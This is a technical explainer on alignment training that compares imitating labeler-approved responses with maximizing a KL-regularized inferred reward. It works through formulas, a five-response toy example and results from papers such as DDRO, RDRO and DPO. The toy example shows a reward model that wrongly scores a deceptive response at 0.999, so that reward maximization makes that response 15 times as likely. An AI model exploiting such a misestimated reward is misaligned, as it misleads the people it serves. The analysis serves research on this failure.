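# Should aligned models imitate approved responses or maximize an inferred reward?

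## From labelers' judgments to a training target

Alignment training is the stage of building a language model in which developers use people's judgments of its responses to change how it responds. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. People, usually called labelers, evaluate particular responses to particular prompts. There are two competing views of how these judgments should shape the model. One is that the model should reproduce the responses labelers approved, each as often as it appears among the approved responses. The other is that the judgments are evidence of what people want, and that the model should maximize a reward inferred from that evidence, usually with a penalty for moving away from the model it started as.

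### Responses, labels and scores

For any prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over responses, which means that every possible response has a probability and the probabilities sum to one. Text consists of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each point in a response the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. To produce a response, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats.

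This distribution is too large to write out. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the number of possible hundred-token texts at roughly 10^470, for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Developers can only draw samples from the distribution or compute the probability of one response at a time. A high probability means that a response is typical but, as Aboulalaâ stresses, not that it is correct, since nothing in the pretraining objective refers to whether a statement is true.

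The *reference model*, written p_ref, is the model before alignment training, and labelers judge its responses. It has usually had further training after pretraining. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard pipeline, in which developers have already trained the reference model on example answers by experts.

Labelers' judgments mostly come in two forms. An approval label is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response, and *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes training methods that use only these labels. In a pairwise comparison, the labeler picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. In *Lecture 2* of a course on post-training, Lambert gives two one-sentence answers to the question of why the sky is blue. One explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones;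 the other mentions light, the atmosphere "and stuff". The labeler picks the first. This choice records which answer is better, but not whether either is good.

The *approval probability* a(y) is the chance that a labeler approves response y. The prompt is fixed throughout, so the notation omits it. Labelers disagree, so a(y) usually lies between 0 and 1, but it is exactly 0 or 1 when an automatic verifier, such as a proof checker, replaces the labeler. The *approval rate* P(+) is the average of a(y) over the reference model's responses, which is the share of those responses that labelers approve.

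Now suppose a developer samples many responses from the reference model and discards those that labelers reject. A response y survives with probability a(y), so among the survivors it appears with frequency

p+(y) = p_ref(y) × a(y) / P(+).

The *approved-response distribution* is the distribution of responses given a positive judgment. *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) writes it as p+, and this report uses the same notation. On the view that favors imitation, this distribution is the training target. *Filtered fine-tuning* trains a model to reproduce the responses that labelers approved.

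The rival view is that models should maximize an *inferred reward* r(y), a single score that a network called a *reward model* computes from a prompt and a response. Lambert writes that developers usually build a reward model by adding a final layer with one output to a language model. They then train it on comparisons so that preferred responses score higher, generally under the Bradley-Terry model, in which the gap between two scores determines the odds of preferring one response to the other. Only the gaps matter, so adding ten to every score leaves those odds unchanged. Developers can also train a network on approval labels, and then its output estimates a(y) and the scale has a meaning.

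Either way, reinforcement learning then uses the scores to train the model. The model produces responses, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

### KL divergence and its two directions

Both views need a way to say how far one distribution is from another. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler or *KL divergence*:

KL(P ‖ Q) = the sum, over all responses y, of P(y) × ln(P(y) / Q(y)).

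With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. It is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are the same distribution. Swapping P and Q generally changes its value, which can confuse people.

Take a target that gives two responses, A and B, a probability of 0.5 each, and a model that gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. Then

- KL(target ‖ model) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats
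- KL(model ‖ target) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

This modest gap widens as the model gives B less probability. When that probability is 0.001, KL(target ‖ model) rises to 2.76 nats, while KL(model ‖ target) rises only to 0.69. As the probability approaches zero, the first grows without limit, but the second can never pass ln 2, about 0.693. KL(target ‖ model) averages over what the target produces, so half of its weight falls on B however rarely the model produces it. KL(model ‖ target) averages over what the model produces, so B adds nothing if the model never produces it.

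Exchange the roles and the penalties change places. If the target is almost all A, at 0.999, and the model still produces B half the time, then KL(target ‖ model) is 0.69 nats and KL(model ‖ target) is 2.76. So KL(target ‖ model), the *forward* KL, punishes a model for missing what the target contains. KL(model ‖ target), the *reverse* KL, punishes it for producing what the target lacks. (The names float a little between papers. Zeng and colleagues also write "forward" for a divergence with the model in first place. The order of the two arguments is the safer guide.)

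The difference matters when the model cannot match the target. Suppose the target has two separate clusters of responses, holding 70% and 30% of the probability, and the model can represent only one. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, shows that the reverse KL in this case equals minus the logarithm of the chosen cluster's share. That is 0.36 nats for the larger cluster and 1.20 for the smaller, so minimizing it selects the larger, with no further penalty for leaving the other out. Researchers call this behavior mode-seeking. The forward KL would be infinite for either choice. A slightly more flexible model fitted by forward KL would spread over both clusters and likely give some probability to responses in between that belong to neither, which is called mass-covering behavior.

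If the model can match the target exactly, though, both directions reach zero at the same place, so perfect training would end there with either one. People often leave this out when they repeat the slogan that one direction preserves variety and the other destroys it.

Nobody can sum over a real model's 10^470 responses, so experimenters look for the two kinds of failure by sampling. Where a verifier exists, the usual measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each independent sample is correct with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In practice p is unknown, so experimenters draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that k picked at random from the n include a correct one. If 2 of 10 answers are correct, the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) credits this standard estimator to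 Chen and colleagues' paper on Codex, a code-writing model.

Pass@k can rank models in opposite orders at small and large values of k. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% at every k. A model that solves each problem 30% of the time scores 30% at k = 1 and 97% at k = 10. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses pass@1 for precision and pass@256 for coverage of problems. As *LUMOS* (2026) points out, pass@k ignores how varied the correct answers are, so a model that wrote the same correct proof 256 times would get the maximum score.

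### Choosing a target and fitting a model to it

Training a model on judgments requires deciding which distribution the model should ideally have and how to push an actual network toward it. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, borrows the terms modelling and inference for these decisions and argues for keeping them separate. For instance, a rule that a dialogue system must never curse completely defines a target distribution, in which responses with curses are removed and the rest keep their old proportions. The rule doesn't specify how to produce this behavior. One could train a network to do so, or discard each response that contains a curse and sample again.

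For the reward view, the target comes out of an objective. The developer wants a model q with a high average reward, minus a penalty of beta times KL(q ‖ p_ref). Without the penalty, as Korbak observes, the best possible model gives the single highest-scoring response every time, and this holds even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the best possible model is

p*(y) = p_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / beta) / Z,

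where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the *KL-regularized optimum*. A small beta means strong optimization. Suppose one response scores 0.1 higher than another. With beta at 0.1, the odds between them shift by a factor of 2.7, and with beta at 0.01 by a factor of about 22,000.

The choice of target and the direction of fit are easy to confuse because common practice fixes both at once. Fine-tuning on a set of responses minimizes the forward KL from the distribution that supplied them, as Zeng and colleagues show. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes the reverse KL to p*. Substituting the formula for p* into KL(q ‖ p*) gives ln Z + KL(q ‖ p_ref) − (average reward under q) / beta. Since Z does not depend on q, minimizing this expression is equivalent to maximizing the penalized reward. The reverse KL measures distance from the target, while the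 penalty measures distance from the reference model. An experiment that compares fine-tuning on approved responses with reinforcement learning on a reward model has therefore usually changed both the target and the direction of fit, and either could explain a difference in the results.

The target and the divergence used to fit a model to it can be varied separately. Kruszewski and colleagues fix the target as the reference model restricted to answers that a verifier accepts, and vary only the divergence. With forward KL and all samples drawn from the reference model, their method reduces to filtered fine-tuning. Close to reverse KL, it becomes ordinary reinforcement learning on the verifier's verdicts. They attribute the narrow range of answers that reinforcement learning tends to produce to the reverse KL. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning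 is Designed to Mode Collapse*, attribute the same narrowness to the target. They argue that with the small values of beta in common use, the target p* is itself concentrated almost entirely on one kind of response, so a model that fit it perfectly would be just as narrow. Their remedy is to change the rewards and keep the same divergence. Both explanations could be right in different settings, but they call for different fixes, and observing that reinforcement learning reduces variety is not enough to tell which one applies.

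The direction of fit also affects what a developer needs for training. Fitting p+ by forward KL requires samples from p+, which the developer can get by filtering the reference model's responses. Labelers judge each response only once. Reverse KL requires samples from the model in training, which changes with every update, and a way to score each new response immediately. People are too slow for that, which is a large part of why reward models exist. As the model in training changes, the reward model must also score responses unlike any that labelers saw.

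### Five responses to one prompt

In this example, a prompt has only five possible responses, so we can compute what each proposal would do. The numbers are fictional, chosen to make the differences easy to see.

| Response | Reference probability p_ref(y) | True approval probability a(y) | Learned estimate of a(y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Good | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Excellent | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
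| Bad | 0.0999 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Deceptive | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.999 |

The plain response is adequate and common. The excellent response is better, but labelers approve it only slightly more often, and the reference model rarely produces it. Labelers would nearly always reject the deceptive response if they examined it properly. A developer who wants to maximize reward can use the last column, or an increasing function of it such as its logarithm, as the inferred reward.

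Multiplying the two middle columns and adding the products gives the reference model's true approval rate, which is 0.48 + 0.225 + 0.0475 + 0.01 + almost nothing, or about 0.76.

The learned estimates are exactly right except in the last row, where the estimate is 0.999 instead of 0.05. This error is easy to make because the reference model gives the deceptive response only once in 10,000 tries. A set of 2,000 labeled samples therefore has about an 82% chance of containing no instance of it, in which case the network's score for it is extrapolated from other responses. The error is also hard to notice. It changes the average approval by less than 0.0001, so a developer who compared the network's average with the labelers' would find nothing wrong.

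## The case for imitating approved responses

Bayes' rule leads to the same approved-response distribution as filtering does. It combines p_ref(y) and a(y) into the chance that a response was y, given that a labeler approved it:

p+(y) = P(y | +) = P(+ | y) × P(y) / P(+) = a(y) × p_ref(y) / P(+).

On this reading, alignment training is a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and approval as the evidence. The formula has no parameter like beta for a developer to choose.

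### How far imitation can move a model

Dividing both sides by p_ref(y) gives the factor by which each response becomes more or less likely, which is a(y) / P(+). An approval probability cannot exceed 1, so this factor cannot exceed 1 / P(+). In the five-response example the approval rate is 0.76, and no response can become more than 1.31 times as likely as before. These are the results with the learned approvals, including the mistaken 0.999 for the deceptive response:

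| Response | Reference probability | Probability under p+ | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.60 | 0.63 | 1.05 |
| Good | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.18 |
| Excellent | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.25 |
| Bad | 0.0999 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Deceptive | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1.31 |

The true approval rate rises from 0.76 to 0.83, almost entirely because the bad response has nearly disappeared. Imitation cannot make a rare response much more common here, whether the response is good or bad. The network scores the deceptive response above all the others, yet the model's rate of producing it rises only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.3 in 10,000. The excellent response rises only from 5% to 6%.

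If the estimates are accurate, the gain in approval equals the variance of a(y) across the reference model's responses, divided by P(+), so imitation changes almost nothing when labelers like all of those responses about equally.

The limit is looser when labelers approve a smaller share of responses. If they approve 1% of the responses to a hard prompt, a good response can become 100 times as likely, and so can a bad one that they always approve by mistake.

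When a verifier replaces the labeler, every correct answer becomes 1 / P(+) times as likely and every wrong one gets probability zero. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the resulting distribution, p+, is closer to the reference model than any other distribution that produces only valid responses. For any such distribution q, KL(q ‖ p_ref) equals KL(q ‖ p+) + ln(1 / P(+)). The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only when q is p+.

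### Imitating the winners of comparisons

Many datasets contain comparisons and no approval labels. A developer can still imitate, by training on the winner of each pair. Suppose both responses in a pair come from the reference model, and let w(y) be the average chance that y beats another response from that model. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, show that the winners follow a distribution proportional to p_ref(y) × w(y). Every pair has one winner, so w averages one half, and the full formula is

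p_win(y) = 2 × p_ref(y) × w(y).

Since w(y) cannot exceed 1, no response can become more than twice as likely. This limit is the same for every prompt, unlike 1 / P(+).

Suppose labelers always rank the five responses in the order excellent, good, plain, bad, deceptive, and toss a coin when both responses in a pair are identical. The excellent response's share then rises from 5% to 9.8% and the good one's from 25% to 41%, while the plain one's falls from 60% to 48%. This is a bigger shift toward quality than approval labels produced, because labelers approve the plain response nearly as often as the excellent one but never prefer it to the excellent one. If they wrongly ranked the deceptive response first, its share would rise from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000.

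Zhang and Ranganath also calculate that a model that matched this target would beat the reference model at a rate of one half plus twice the variance of w. The variance is largest when labelers rank all responses strictly and no two samples are identical. In that case w is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12 and the win rate is two thirds. More data cannot raise this maximum, whereas a model that gave only the best response would win nearly every time.

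Imitation has a low ceiling, but models trained this way do reach their predicted win rates. Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on two public datasets, using one judge model for both the preferences and the final evaluation. Fine-tuning on winners achieved about the win rate that the theory predicts. Reinforcement learning fell well short of its own prediction and did no better when they replaced the reward model with the judge, so they attribute the shortfall to the difficulty of optimization. Even so, on one dataset, reinforcement learning on a reward model won between 55% and 70% of comparisons with the starting model, depending on beta, and the top of that range exceeds the theoretical limit for imitating winners.

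### Three arguments for the target

Kruszewski and colleagues argue for stating the target openly instead of inheriting one from a training objective. A developer can then compute how likely any given response should be. The only unknown in that calculation is P(+), which a developer with a verifier can estimate by sampling. If the trained model behaves badly, the developer can check whether the target was bad or training failed to reach it.

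Another argument is that imitation needs no theory of how people choose. Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, object that the usual reward model assumes the Bradley-Terry model, and they prove that some preferences do not fit it. Suppose labelers prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with the same probability t, which is not one half. Under Bradley-Terry, the three score gaps must then be equal. They must also sum to zero, because they start and end at A, so each gap is zero and t must be one half. This contradicts the assumption about t, so the model cannot fit these preferences even with more data.

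Such a cycle may not harm the trained model. If the three responses are equally common, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives them equal scores, and maximizing that reward with a KL penalty leaves the model unchanged. Imitating the winners also leaves it unchanged, because each response wins half of its comparisons. Some methods that learn a distribution still rely on the Bradley-Terry assumption. *Beyond RLHF* (2025), for example, treats alignment as learning a target distribution from comparisons, but assumes that the comparisons follow Bradley-Terry.

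The third argument is that the target keeps all the approved alternatives. If the reference model writes a proof by induction three times as often as a proof by contradiction, and a verifier accepts both, the target keeps the ratio at three to one. Whether trained models do the same is an empirical question. The target also keeps the reference model's other tendencies, so the plain response in the example is still ten times as common as the excellent one.

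### Filtered fine-tuning

The simplest way to train toward p+ is filtered fine-tuning, which uses the same loss as pretraining. Engineers often call this rejection sampling. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as one of the most widely used and least documented methods, and lists WebGPT and Llama 2 Chat among the systems that used it. Such systems typically keep the responses that a reward model scores highest. This filter is stricter than approval and gives a different target from p+.

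Filtered fine-tuning is popular partly because it is stable. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) attributes this to leaving rejected responses out of the loss. With only approved responses, the objective has an upper bound, because a log-probability cannot exceed zero. A method that keeps pushing down the log-probability of rejected responses may never settle, because that value can fall without limit. *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) compared a supervised method with reinforcement learning, varying the training settings over 100 runs. The supervised method repeatedly samples responses, fine-tunes on the one that a reward model scores highest, and adds a KL penalty. None of its runs diverged, compared with 37% of the reinforcement learning runs, and the reward rose in 85% of its runs, compared with 15%. Since both methods used a reward model, this is evidence for the supervised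 loss, but only weak evidence on whether models should imitate approved responses or maximize an inferred reward.

Training on a finite sample causes a different problem. Long responses are almost never identical, so each approved response usually appears once in the data, however likely it was under the reference model. *TailSFT* (2026) warns that ordinary fine-tuning can fit these accidental frequencies and lose the proportions that p+ is supposed to preserve. It proposes stopping training on a response once the model has improved enough on it relative to the starting model.

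In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) compared filtered fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, using the same verifier and prompts for both. The task was to filter and transform a range of integers and report a single number. For filtered fine-tuning, Chaudhry drew 192 answers to each training prompt from Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, and fine-tuned it on the correct ones. The reinforcement learning method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Chaudhry used 27 runs to find good settings for fine-tuning and none to find them for GRPO.

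When the models always chose the most likely next token, GRPO still beat fine-tuning by 8 to 11 percentage points. The starting model solved 67% of new problems, the fine-tuned models 66 to 70%, and the GRPO models 74 to 79%. With random sampling, the starting model answered 42.5% correctly, the fine-tuned models 51 to 54%, and the GRPO models 70 to 77%. Even the gain from fine-tuning may come mostly from formatting, since a control model rewarded for any clearly stated answer, right or wrong, reached 60%.

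These results do not count against p+ itself, because every answer under p+ would be correct. The fine-tuned models were far from that target on new problems. The mix of training data is probably part of the reason. Easy prompts yield more correct answers, and only 595 of the 7,961 answers that Chaudhry kept from the mixed set came from its hardest third. Three rounds of filtering, with new samples from the improving model each time, recovered 3.2 points of a 10.9-point gap. Repeated filtering with a verifier leaves the target unchanged, because correct answers pass every time. But if the filter is human approval, each round multiplies the probabilities by a(y) again, so the limit of 1 / P(+) no longer holds for all the rounds combined. Chaudhry's study covers one artificial task, one model and about 100 training prompts, so the size of the gap may differ in other settings.

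### Learning from rejected responses too

Filtered fine-tuning throws away the rejected responses. Higuchi and Suzuki's method, Direct Density Ratio Optimization (DDRO), uses them and keeps p+ as the target. It starts from the fact that every response from the reference model is either approved or rejected. If p−(y) is the distribution of rejected responses and t is the approval rate, then

p_ref(y) = t × p+(y) + (1 − t) × p−(y).

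Dividing by p+(y) gives p_ref(y) / p+(y) = t + (1 − t) × g*(y), where g*(y) = p−(y) / p+(y). A developer who knew g* could recover p+ from the reference model. In the five-response example, g* is about 0.8 for the plain response and 29 for the bad one, which is far more common among rejected responses than approved ones.

The next step is to put the model in training, q, in the place of p+:

g_q(y) = (p_ref(y) / q(y) − t) / (1 − t).

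The language model now also serves as an estimate of the ratio. Before training, q is the reference model and g_q is 1 everywhere. If g_q equals g*, then q is p+.

Higuchi and Suzuki measure the mismatch with a Bregman divergence. For a strictly convex function f, this is the height of f at g* above its tangent at g_q, or f(g*) − f(g_q) − f′(g_q) × (g* − g_q). It is zero only when the two ratios are equal. The true ratio g* is unknown, but it drops out when the divergence is averaged over approved responses. Weighting approved responses by p−/p+ turns their average into an average over rejected responses, so the two sets of samples are enough to compute the loss, up to a constant.

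For one choice of f, this becomes the loss of logistic regression:

average over approved responses of ln(1 + g_q) + average over rejected responses of ln(1 + 1/g_q).

This is how one would train a classifier to tell approved responses from rejected ones, except that the classifier is built from the language model's own probabilities, so training it also trains the model.

Higuchi and Suzuki prove that this procedure is statistically consistent, meaning that with enough data the model converges to p+ if the network can represent it. Their theorem bounds the average squared difference between q(y) and p+(y). One part of the bound shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of approved or rejected samples, whichever is smaller. The other part depends on how closely the network can match p+.

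The theorem guarantees little about any real dataset. Its bound includes a factor of 1/m², where m is the smallest probability that p+ gives to any response it can produce. If p+ can produce all 10^470 hundred-token texts, that factor is at least 10^940. The squared difference is also a weak measure for long texts. If neither distribution gives any response a probability above one in a million, the squared difference is at most 10^−12 even before training.

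(The paper also contains a sign error. It prints the KL-regularized optimum with exp(−r/beta), which would make the highest-scoring responses the least likely. The exponent should be positive. DDRO uses no reward, so the slip does not affect it.)

### DDRO in experiments

Higuchi and Suzuki trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and LLaMA 7B. They first compared DDRO with two other methods that learn from approval labels. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) is based on a theory of how people weigh gains and losses, and Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) trains the model as a classifier of good and bad responses. On four benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and truthfulness, DDRO mostly matched or beat both. LLaMA 7B solved 9.9% of grade-school math problems when trained with DDRO, against 8.2% with BCO and 5.9% with KTO. Many of the other differences mean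 little, because the Pythia models solved under 3% of the math problems and scored about 25% on the knowledge test, the score expected from guessing.

The exception was AlpacaEval, the only one of the five benchmarks that measures whether a judge prefers the responses. The judge is a language model, and the scores are corrected for length. KTO beat DDRO on this benchmark with all four models, by 14 to 15 percentage points. This was by far the largest gap between the two methods, though the paper calls it a slight lead.

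DDRO beat Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which fits a model directly to comparisons under Bradley-Terry, by 4 to 8 points on AlpacaEval, even though Higuchi and Suzuki split the pairs into separate approved and rejected responses for DDRO. On the other benchmarks, the two methods scored within two points of each other.

None of this shows how close the models came to p+. The theory assumes that the labeled responses come from the reference model, but all four models trained on the same public datasets, which can't have been sampled from all four.

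The training procedure also departs from the theory. In early experiments, Higuchi and Suzuki found that the gradients, which set the size of each update, sometimes spiked. This may be because, under the formula for g_q, the loss for a rejected response grows without limit as q(y) approaches p_ref(y) / t and is undefined beyond that point. With t at 0.5, a 200-token response reaches that point if each of its tokens becomes 0.35% more likely.

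To prevent the spikes, they passed each term of the loss through a function that flattens out at large values. This clipped loss no longer has p+ as its optimum. If each response is treated separately, the loss is lowest when the model raises the probability of any response less than half as common among rejected responses as among approved ones all the way to p_ref(y) / t, and never produces any response more than twice as common among rejected ones. The requirement that probabilities sum to one makes this less extreme, but the clipped loss still exaggerates the labelers' judgments. The KL penalty in the objective might have limited this, but Higuchi and Suzuki left it out of the gradient, so it had no effect on training.

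### A ratio with an upper limit

DDRO estimates the ratio p−/p+, which has no upper limit because some responses are common among the rejected and almost absent among the approved. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, fix this with RDRO, which estimates p+(y) / p_ref(y) instead. This ratio is the factor a(y) / P(+), which cannot exceed 1 / P(+).

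The model's own estimate of this ratio is r_q(y) = q(y) / p_ref(y). Writing α for the assumed approval rate, the logistic loss becomes

- (1 + α) × ln(1 + r_q) − ln r_q for each approved response
- (1 − α) × ln(1 + r_q) for each rejected response.

Training on an approved response raises its probability until r_q reaches 1/α and lowers it beyond that point. Each response's weight in the gradient is at most 1 in absolute value, so a few extreme responses cannot dominate an update. The method needs no clipping, so developers train with the same loss that the consistency theorem covers. The new bound also has no 1/m² factor, though it still measures squared differences between probabilities.

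Takahashi and colleagues trained two Qwen 2.5 and two Llama 3 models and measured how often their responses beat GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval. On the helpfulness dataset that Higuchi and Suzuki had used, the win rates for Llama 3 8B were 17.3% with RDRO, 15.7% with DDRO and 9.3% with KTO. RDRO's lead was smaller on the other three models. On a second dataset, which pairs an approved response with a rejected one for every prompt, RDRO and DDRO were about equal. DPO, which could use the pairs, clearly beat RDRO on both Qwen models (12.4% to 8.8% on the larger one) but lost to it on both Llama models.

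KTO's large lead over DDRO disappeared in these experiments, and the learning rate may be the reason. Higuchi and Suzuki trained KTO at the rate its developers recommend, ten times the rate they used for DDRO, while Takahashi and colleagues used the lower rate for every method. The models and the judge also differ between the two papers, so it is unclear whether either density ratio method beats a well-tuned KTO.

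The training records support the diagnosis of DDRO. With clipping, DDRO had small gradients but moved the probabilities of both approved and rejected responses far from the reference model's. RDRO had larger gradients but moved the model less.

RDRO still assumes the same approval rate, α, for every prompt. Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that this is probably false for their datasets, and report that win rates changed little when they varied α. The assumption could do much more harm on hard problems. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 10% of the time. Under p+, each correct answer becomes ten times as likely, so the model is always right. With α at 0.5, the loss stops increasing a correct answer's probability once it has doubled, which would leave the model right only 20% of the time. DDRO has the same cap. Takahashi and colleagues propose estimating α separately for each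 prompt with a small additional model, which would raise the cap where approval is rare.

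## The case for maximizing an inferred reward

Training a model to imitate approved responses can make a response at most 1 / P(+) times as likely as it was before training, where P(+) is the probability that the original model's response is approved. Maximizing an inferred reward removes this limit, but the developer needs a score for every response and a rule for turning the scores into probabilities.

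### Inferring a reward from comparisons

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a labeler prefers y to y′ is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′)))).

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible. The loss for one comparison is ln(1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. This loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower.

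*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) traces the standard pipeline of reward modeling and reinforcement learning to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper. Developers collect comparisons because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to give one an absolute score.

The loss depends only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so the comparisons leave one additive constant undetermined for each prompt. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves that changing this constant affects neither the KL-regularized optimum nor which response ranks first. But because the constant can differ between prompts, a score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another is no evidence that the model answered the first prompt better.

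Sometimes the comparisons leave more than this undetermined. Suppose labelers compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals. Adding 5 to the score of every refusal then leaves the loss unchanged, although it could turn a model that answers into one that refuses. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives this example, along with a similar one in which the same can happen because labelers never compare answers that use a search tool with answers that don't. The paper's broader claim, that Bradley-Terry training captures only which response people prefer and not by how much, is too strong. If comparisons link all the responses and the Bradley-Terry model is correct, how often people choose one response over another determines the difference between their scores.

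That frequency also sets the reward's scale. If labelers prefer one response to another 75% of the time, the gap between their scores is ln 3, or 1.10. If they do so 90% of the time, it is 2.20. If they never disagree, no finite gap is large enough, and the gap keeps growing until training stops. The same beta can therefore have different effects on different datasets, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving beta.

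Approval labels can also produce a Bradley-Terry reward. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that if winners and losers are drawn independently from two distributions, the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly, and the reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the winners' distribution to the losers'. If a developer pairs random approved responses with random rejected ones, this reward is ln(p+(y) / p−(y)). By Bayes' rule, that equals the log-odds of approval, ln(a(y) / (1 − a(y))), plus a constant. The density ratio methods of the previous section estimate much the same quantity, but use it to imitate.

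### The best model under a KL penalty

The developer now looks for the model q that maximizes

J(q) = sum of q(y) × r(y) − beta × sum of q(y) × ln(q(y) / p_ref(y)).

Since r(y) equals beta × ln exp(r(y) / beta), the two sums combine into one:

J(q) = −beta × sum of q(y) × ln( q(y) / [p_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / beta)] ).

The expression in square brackets would be a probability distribution if its values summed to one. They sum to Z, so dividing by Z gives the distribution p*(y) = p_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / beta) / Z, and

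J(q) = beta × ln Z − beta × KL(q ‖ p*).

The first term is the same for every q, and the KL divergence is zero only when q is p*, so p* is the only optimum. The derivation assumes nothing about r except that Z is finite, so r can be a Bradley-Terry score, an approval probability or a verifier's verdict.

Korbak observed that without the penalty, the best model always gives the highest-scoring response. In the five-response example, this is the deceptive response, which has a true approval probability of 0.05. With the penalty, a response's original probability still affects its final probability, and a response that the reference model can never produce keeps a probability of zero.

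Here is the same example with the learned approval as the reward and beta at 0.05:

| Response | Reference probability | Imitation (p+) | KL-regularized optimum | Optimum relative to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Good | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 2.1 |
| Excellent | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 5.8 |
| Bad | 0.0999 | 0.01 | 0.00000002 | 0.0000002 |
| Deceptive | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0015 | 15 |

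True approval rises to 0.90 at the optimum, compared with 0.83 under imitation and 0.76 for the reference model. The optimum makes the excellent response more common than the plain one, while imitation barely changes the balance between them. The deceptive response also becomes 15 times as likely, but at 0.15% it is still too rare to lower the average much.

A trained network will not match p* exactly, but its distribution will be close to p* if it earns nearly the same average reward and moves no further from the reference model than p* does. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that if such a network's average reward falls short of p*'s by e, its KL divergence from p* is at most e / beta. With beta at 0.05, a shortfall of 0.01 allows a divergence of up to 0.2 nats.

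Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(y) = beta × ln(p*(y) / p_ref(y)) + beta × ln Z.

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. DPO can therefore compute the Bradley-Terry loss from the language model's own probabilities, without a separate reward model. Kang proves that the two methods' losses are equal on any set of comparisons, so with exact optimization they produce the same model. Real training is never exact, so the results can differ.

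### What a reward makes possible

Comparisons can separate excellent responses from acceptable ones even when labelers approve both. When labelers always ranked the five responses from excellent down to deceptive, training on the winners of comparisons raised the frequency of the excellent response only from 5% to 9.8%. A developer can instead use the same comparisons to derive a reward w(y), the chance that a response y beats one from the reference model. This reward is 0.975 for the excellent response, 0.825 for the good one and 0.40 for the plain one. With beta at 0.05, the optimal policy gives the excellent response 80% of the time and the good one almost all of the rest, and true approval reaches 0.94. The example assumes that labelers can reliably tell excellent from good, which they may not be able to do on hard prompts.

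A reward model can also score responses that nobody has labeled, so a developer can let the language model generate new ones and reinforce the best. A network trained by imitation also generalizes to new prompts, but it provides no separate evaluation of its own responses.

How well a reward model generalizes depends on the comparisons it is trained on. Pukdee and colleagues trained four simple reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset, using internal features of Llama 3.1 8B. They then tested all four on pairs from one of those datasets, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback ranked 82% of the test pairs correctly, and the others ranked 74%, 75% and 78% correctly. Guessing would give 50%, so most of the advantage over guessing carried over. The two weakest models were trained on data that focuses on safety, while UltraFeedback covers general instructions.

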